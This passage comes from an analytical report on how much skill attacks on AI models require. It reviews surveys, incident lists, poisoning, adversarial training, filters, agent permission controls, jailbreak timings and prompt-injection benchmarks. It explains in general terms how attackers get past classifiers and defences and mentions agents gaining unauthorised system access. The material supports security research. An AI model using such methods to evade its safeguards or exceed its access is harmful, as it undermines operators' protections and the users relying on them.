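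In a third case, a video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. A specially made file could make FFmpeg contact the company's internal systems. The attack took ordinary hacking skill and would have worked just as well on a product without AI, because the weakness was unrelated to the model.

These examples support the conclusion about gradients, but they don't show that beginners could have done the same. Microsoft set up the team in 2018, and its early work included evasion attacks on classifiers. The team also brings in specialists in subjects such as medicine when it can't judge a model's answer itself. People with this much experience may choose a simple attack because they know which simple attacks are worth trying.

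The review is also a summary of professional experience, not an experiment. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many operations used simple methods or how often each method succeeded. Their evidence about real attackers comes partly from the 100 phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other on that point.

Some of the team's expertise is now available through PyRIT, a free software framework. It includes collections of prompts, tools for rewriting them in different encodings, and automated attacks that use one language model to try to jailbreak another. PyRIT can spare users from inventing an attack, but they still need to work with Python code and choose a sensible target. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use such a tool too.

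### How many practitioners have met an attack

Grosse and colleagues asked their 139 participants whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes. The researchers then read the participants' descriptions:

| What the participant described | Participants |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
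| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five people, or 3.6% of the sample, therefore described an attack on machine learning itself. Even that count may be too high, because two of the three evasion reports were about self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the participants doubted that anybody had caused the errors deliberately. Without those two reports, the count falls to three people, or about 2%.

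The figure could also be too low. Some of the nine unclear replies may have referred to real attacks, and the comments posted to test a spam filter came up under a different question. Many companies might regard such behaviour as ordinary spam rather than an attack on a model.

The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities. Members of one community, for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, presumably knew more about these attacks than most practitioners. Nine people looked at the questionnaire but declined to take part because they felt they knew too little, hadn't encountered the subject or didn't consider it relevant. The survey appeared in July 2022, before ChatGPT, so it provides almost no evidence about prompt attacks.

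Participants who weren't worried about attacks seldom gave difficulty as the reason. In 14 replies, people dismissed poisoning because outsiders couldn't reach their data, in eight because they doubted that anybody would want to attack them, and in only three because poisoning was hard to carry out. The answers about evasion were similar, with 11 mentioning access, seven motive and three difficulty. Four others considered evasion a relevant threat because it was easy. These are opinions, and fewer than a third of the participants claimed any knowledge of attacks on machine learning, but the replies suggest that practitioners rely much more on keeping attackers out than on the attacks being difficult.

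### How much access outsiders have

In a later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) questioned 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 to learn whether attackers in practice would have the access that research papers assume. The paper does not report how many participants had encountered an attack.

White-box evasion would rarely have been possible, since only 4.1% of participants said that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but kept the model private, which makes a black-box attack possible.

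Participants also estimated how many answers an outsider could get from their model in the whole time it was available. Grosse and colleagues compared these estimates with the number of queries that published black-box evasion attacks needed:

| Queries allowed | Participants | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
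| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.5% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most companies in the sample therefore allowed either very few queries or as many as an outsider wanted. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who needed at least 3,083 test emails, could have attacked at most 24% of these systems. Against the others, an attacker would have had to either guess, which takes little skill but often fails, or train a surrogate model, which takes a lot of skill. Restricting access can thus raise the skill an attack requires even if it doesn't make the model harder to fool.

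Access to training data was rarer still. Only 6.6% of participants said outsiders could reach it directly, while 71.6% said it wasn't accessible at all. However, many companies that kept their training data private had collected some of it from public sources. Among those with inaccessible data, 10% got more than three quarters of it that way. An attacker without access to such a company's files could still alter the websites they came from.

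Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers had assumed poisoners could alter more training data than is realistic. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that they compared with their results, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three more than 30%. This criticism applies much less to newer experiments, such as that of Souly and colleagues, who planted a backdoor with 250 documents.

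The survey is also a poor guide to chatbots, because the researchers left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Anyone can usually send messages to a public chatbot, so the main protection these practitioners described doesn't exist there.

### The objections to ATLAS's cases

The best-known collection of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It catalogues attack techniques and includes case studies, many of which people cite as proof that attacks on machine learning happen in the real world. Raff and colleagues examined this claim using eight examples, drawn mainly from ATLAS, with some from well-known research presented as practical.

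They objected to seven of them. In three cases, including Cylance and Proofpoint, someone outside the company had disclosed a weakness, but nobody had confirmed that criminals had exploited it. Three others were academic experiments that didn't account for how a complete system would work.

Some of the attacks also had no obvious purpose. In one experiment, researchers printed a pattern that, when worn on a hat, could stop a facial recognition system from identifying the wearer. But such a large, strange sticker would draw attention to someone trying to avoid notice. In another, researchers copied a commercial translation model for one pair of languages by sending it sentences and training their own model on the answers. To copy a service with more than 100 languages, an attacker would have to repeat the process over 5,000 times, and it might be easier to build a translation service without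 copying.

In one case, a facial recognition company misconfigured a web service, which left its code and training data open to anyone. This could have helped somebody plan a white-box attack, but the mistake was an ordinary security failure and the case involved no attack on a model.

The tax office fraud is the only one of the eight in which criminals clearly attacked a working system for money. Raff and colleagues object that the office could have prevented it with ordinary measures, such as registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key. This is a good argument about how to defend the system, but the attack was still real.

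The main weakness in Raff and colleagues' argument is that they excluded attacks carried out by human effort alone, and gave Tay as an example. They then reported finding no cases of black-box poisoning, suggested that this was because such attacks are difficult, and put the likelihood of one at approximately zero. But Tay looks like such a case, because its users knew nothing about the model's parameters and, by Raff and colleagues' own account, poisoned it.

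The exclusion makes sense for the question they were asking, which was whether companies should pay for models that resist calculated attacks. They work through an example in which a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks. If all errors cost the same, and a resistant model would stop the attacks as well as it handles other inputs, the company should accept a loss of accuracy of at most

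0.95 × 1% = 0.95 percentage points.

Any greater loss would cause more errors than it prevented, even before counting the cost of training. The answer depends on how common attacks are, which can't be determined from ATLAS or the other case studies. However, the cases that Raff and colleagues left out are some of the most useful for judging how much skill attackers need.

### Why incident lists mislead in both directions

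Other lists are much longer than ATLAS but count different things. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,200 incidents since November 2020. The database covers harms and near misses of every kind, so an entry may describe an accident, a biased decision or a scam that used AI, even if nobody attacked a model.

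Even specialists can confuse a failure with an attack. In 2015, a Google algorithm labelled two Black people as "gorillas". Raff and colleagues attribute this to people trying to confuse the algorithm or find its flaws, but according to the headline of the newspaper report they cite, it was a mistake by Google.

AI agents can be attackers as well as targets. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These incidents were serious, but they provide little evidence of how hard it is for a person to attack a model.

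*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports of security incidents with newly collected ones, for a total of only 32. Many resulted from a failure to follow standard security and privacy practices. Published reports tended to leave out details about the company and its system, which made it hard to work out what the attackers wanted.

Researchers' demonstrations are probably overrepresented in lists of incidents. A researcher who defeats a well-known product has good reason to publish a full account, and more ingenious methods are likely to get more attention. This makes attacks look more sophisticated than they usually are. Embarrassing public failures such as Tay are also hard to miss, but they tend to make attacks look easier.

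Attacks that nobody notices or reports are missing from these accounts. A successful fraudster won't publish the method, and a company may not want its customers to know what happened. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), earlier interviews at 28 organisations found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems. They could easily mistake poisoning for bad data. Conversely, one participant in the 2022 survey had seen a model get worse in a way that resembled poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

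Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, conclude that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks on models. This is probably right, but they base it on the 32 incidents and the work of Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds no new evidence. It also doesn't show how often attackers use simple methods against models, and those methods matter most for the claim about skill.

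Better reporting could fill some of these gaps. MITRE has launched a website where companies can report attacks on their models confidentially, according to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and will require companies to keep those systems' logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this minimum may be too short for a gradual attack, because the logs could be gone before anyone realises what happened.

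## Whether defences raise the skill an attacker needs

Many of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' surveys kept outsiders away from their models. A company that runs a public chatbot can't do that, so it has to make attacks harder. Some defences require more expertise from an attacker, while others require more access, money or time, which a layman may have as easily as an expert.

### Checking and filtering training data

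A dataset's publisher can list a cryptographic hash beside each image's web address to stop somebody who buys an expired domain from replacing its images. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single pixel of an image produces a different hash. Anyone who downloads the image recalculates its hash and discards the image if the two hashes don't match.

If the publisher uses a secure hash function, even an expert has no practical way to make a different image with the same hash, so the attacker has to get the poison online before the publisher compiles the list. But the check also discards images that a website has resized or compressed for innocent reasons, so some developers may not want to use it.

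Wikipedia could counter timed edits by copying articles in an unpredictable order, or by copying only edits that have stood for several days. An attacker would then have to write a false edit that volunteers don't notice, which takes some knowledge of the subject and of how Wikipedia works.

Filters that examine the text work best against crude poison. Having a language model rewrite the text removed most of Graf and colleagues' gibberish but did much less to stop their biased claims. Training rules that resist extreme examples can help too, though using medians in the toy spam filter only raised the number of poisoned messages needed from two to three. Published defences have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes defences against poisoning and backdoors among those that later research broke.

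### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it and correct the mistakes this causes. For a classifier, the aim is:

*Choose the parameters that minimise the average, over all training examples, of the largest error an attacker could cause with a permitted change.*

Adversarial training is a two-level problem, like poisoning, but here the attacker solves the inner problem. In a linear spam filter, training has to leave every spam message above the threshold by at least ε times the sum of the absolute weights, where ε is the permitted change to each feature. This is easiest if the filter relies on a few features that strongly separate spam from legitimate mail, because small changes to thousands of weak features would add up.

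The protection covers only the changes that developers plan for. A classifier trained to withstand faint changes to every pixel may still misread a sign with a sticker on it. Similarly, many random byte changes could still defeat Google's more resistant version of Gmail's file-type model.

Developers also train language models to resist planted instructions. They put a hostile sentence in a web page or email, give the model an ordinary task that involves reading the text, and reward the model for finishing the task without obeying the sentence. This overlaps with training a model to rank instructions by their source. An attacker then has to find wording that the training didn't cover, so the bluntest commands are likely to stop working first.

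OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The model's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives its success rate against indirect prompt injection as 99.79%, up from 96.23%, which means failures became about 18 times rarer. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red for this test, so the model had already been trained against a similar attacker.

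### Filters around the model

A developer can also put classifiers before and after a language model. An input classifier checks a user's message or a web page before the language model processes it. An output classifier checks the reply and can block it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for instance, are trained on examples generated to match written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

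To get past these filters, a jailbreak must hide the forbidden request from the classifiers while leaving it clear enough for the main model to answer. Heavier disguise may get past the classifiers but produce a useless answer. Filters can also reduce the feedback an attacker gets, because a standard refusal contains less information than a chatbot's explanation of why it refused.

A weak filter may add little protection. Anthropic tested AI agents in a web browser against an automated attacker that adapted its attempts and had 100 tries at each scenario. The original safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. The technology site VentureBeat reports that safeguards cut the rate from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5% in a separate browser test of the later Opus 4.8.

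Filters can also block legitimate users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company is temporarily keeping a wider safety margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity while it tries to reduce false alarms.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Another approach is to accept that hostile text will sometimes get through and to limit what it can do. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites several such designs, including CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, FIDES uses information-flow control, a technique from ordinary computer security. It labels each piece of data by how far it can be trusted, and the label stays with the data as the agent uses it. Before the agent calls a tool, a conventional program checks the labels against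 a set of rules.

Suppose an assistant with access to a calendar reads the tomato page with the hidden request about watering cans. The rules could forbid it from changing the calendar after reading an untrusted page unless the user approves. Without that approval, the program will block the reminder however the seller rewords the request. This is the defence against prompt injection that most resembles a parameterised query, because ordinary code makes the decision and the wording of the page doesn't affect it.

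The attacker would have to find a mistake in the rules, a harmful action the rules allow, or a user who approves requests without reading them. Finding a mistake takes knowledge of the system and probably of software security, which few laymen have. But the seller can still get a watering can into the summary, because the assistant has to be able to write summaries. Strict rules also make some agents less useful, such as one that pays invoices from an inbox and so has to act on text written by strangers.

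Developers can instead tell the model to ask for approval before doing anything important. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol such a policy in simulated office work, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Those tests used ambiguous tasks and complicated permissions to cause mistakes, so they don't show how well the policy would withstand a planted instruction. The policy also works only if the model follows it, whereas a design like FIDES applies its rules in a separate program.

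### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much work it takes to defeat some of these defences. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests to the same model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says they found one in every system they tested.

In one test involving requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to do this. In a test of another system, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

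The two attacks also required different kinds of work. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, so a proficient person who knew where to look might have managed it. In the other test, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to do this, but it gives no measurements for novices. The comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects.

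Defences on other subjects were much weaker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gave a figure of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reported that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can switch off any separate filters and cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse. Somebody has to know how to do this, but once they publish the altered model, other people can use it without a jailbreak.

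Making a model more capable doesn't seem to protect it much. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language that the model monitoring it doesn't.

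Companies have also put more effort into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. This particularly affects laymen who depend on copied attacks.

### When attackers adapt to a defence

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in October 2025. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but had usually tested them with a fixed set of old attacks or with general-purpose automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

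Nasr and colleagues chose attacks to suit each defence and revised them according to the results. They used several automated methods and also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. These are some of the results for automated attacks on defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
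|---|---|---|
| Marking trusted text, or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training on planted instructions (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
| Four classifiers that scan for attacks | – | 71% for one, above 90% for at least two others |
| Running the agent again without the user's request, to see whether it takes the same action (MELON) | – | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

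People did even better than the automated search in the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used to compare them. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A single success by anyone in the group was enough, so this doesn't mean that each participant could beat every defence.

The experiment shows that a determined expert could break these defences, but it wasn't designed to measure how much skill this took. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how difficult that was, and they assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power. Their automated attack on the classifiers also received each classifier's confidence score, which an outsider might not be able to see.

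A defence that fails this test may therefore still stop many attackers. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend classifiers as limited protection against some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the instructions researchers have found on the live web are blunt orders to abandon the task, which even an imperfect classifier should often catch. The difficulty of an attack also depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence. Against MELON, full knowledge raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. Keeping the details secret therefore helped a little, but the attack usually worked without that knowledge.

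### What the latest system cards measure

Developers have improved their models considerably since then. Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish results from a benchmark made by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. The version OpenAI used contains 1,810 attacks, selected from competitions in early 2026, on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer through its screen. The benchmark estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds for each harmful action, then averages these chances. The average was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

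Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results for other models from July. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, well below the 27.0% in OpenAI's card. The two companies may have used different sets of attacks or versions of the model, so it would be unwise to conclude that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

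Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the model, released in September, is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the slightly more cautious system card, Anthropic says the model did similarly or better on every prompt-injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Gray Swan's benchmark mostly measures how well copied attacks work. Competitors wrote the attacks before Opus 5 and Astra came out, and they aren't rewritten when they fail. A low score therefore means that a layman using a large collection of experts' attacks would have little success, but it doesn't show how an expert would do with a new attack.

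Tests with adaptive attackers tell us more about what experts can do. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. These results come from Anthropic's own system card and cover one type of product, so they don't rule out better attacks.

The same model can be much easier to attack in one product than in another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. The route of attack also matters for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which resisted direct prompt injection well but was more vulnerable to attacks through tools and outside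 content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

These figures also help show how far persistence can replace skill. The table compares the measured rates with those that the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ predicts for independent attempts. It also includes older results for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The tests differ, so the rows don't rank the models.

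| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Repeated attempts helped in every case, but less than the formula predicts. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, as was the case in the March 2026 competition.

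### When a model writes the attacks

AI systems can now generate and refine attacks on other AI systems, so in principle a person with little skill can state a goal and leave the wording to a model. Yu and colleagues' automated system did some of this in 2024, but it relied on changes that the researchers had identified. A more capable model may be able to work out such changes itself.

Kurakin and colleagues of Google DeepMind argue that automated attacks are becoming more important as older attacks stop working. They report that attacks taken from Gray Swan's public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their automated attacker still succeeded against every model they tested, including four versions of Gemini. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash were particularly vulnerable to it.

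In each of Kurakin and colleagues' 100 artificial scenarios, the attacker had to make an agent use a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one, an agent booking a tutoring session had to record somebody's health measurements. Most of these actions were harmless, so a model that took them might still refuse to steal a password. The researchers chose harmless actions to test whether a model follows planted instructions separately from whether it recognises danger, and they point out that several harmless-looking steps can together cause harm. They also switched off the protections outside the Gemini models. Their results therefore show that the models themselves remain vulnerable, but not how often an attack would harm someone using a finished product.

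The attacker's model made a large difference. Every target became less resistant when Kurakin and colleagues attacked it with a more capable model. Two people with equally little skill could therefore get very different results if only one had access to a strong model and the money for many attempts.

Access is still an obstacle. Researchers rarely release their automated attackers because they worry about misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one that was public and reproducible, and it had very little success even against the previous generation of models. Anyone building their own has to program it, unless a model can do that too, and needs a model that won't refuse to help. They also need a way to test each attempt, which is easy with a public chatbot but harder with a company's private agent.

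Developers can use automated attackers before criminals do, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. They can run many attacks on their own model and retrain it before release, which gives them an advantage. But a criminal can wait until the model is released and then focus entirely on whatever weakness remains, possibly with a stronger attacking model than the developer had.

### The weakest product that will do the job

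Attacking the best-defended products by hand clearly takes more skill than it used to. Blunt commands and copied prompts now fail more often, and an expert can need hours to develop a new universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Automated attack tools may lower the skill needed again, but for now they mostly help people who have access to good ones.

An attacker can choose the product with the weakest defences. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to jailbreak each of nine chatbots, but only 10 minutes to jailbreak a tenth one. The average is more than six hours, but an attacker who can use any of them needs only 10 minutes. UK AISI found that even among very recent systems, some fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours.

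How freely an attacker can choose a model depends on the attack. Someone who wants a fake news story can try one chatbot after another, or download an open-weight model that no longer refuses anything. Someone who wants to steal from a particular company has to attack the agent that company uses. The watering-can seller is somewhere between the two. They can't choose which assistants read their page, but they gain something even if only the weakest ones follow the hidden request.

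Weaker products will probably remain common because they are often cheaper. Claude Haiku 5.5, a budget model Anthropic released in October 2026, resists prompt injection better than any earlier Haiku model and largely matches Anthropic's strongest models in tests with adaptive attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was still less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a computer through a graphical interface.

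An attacker who needs something that only the most capable models can do has fewer models to choose from. If those models are also the best defended, switching to a weaker one doesn't help, and the extra hours of expert work make a real difference. UK AISI describes this as a way to gain time for other precautions. It doesn't expect the advantage to last, because the cost of developing a model of a given capability has fallen quickly, and each new developer has to decide how much to spend on defending it.
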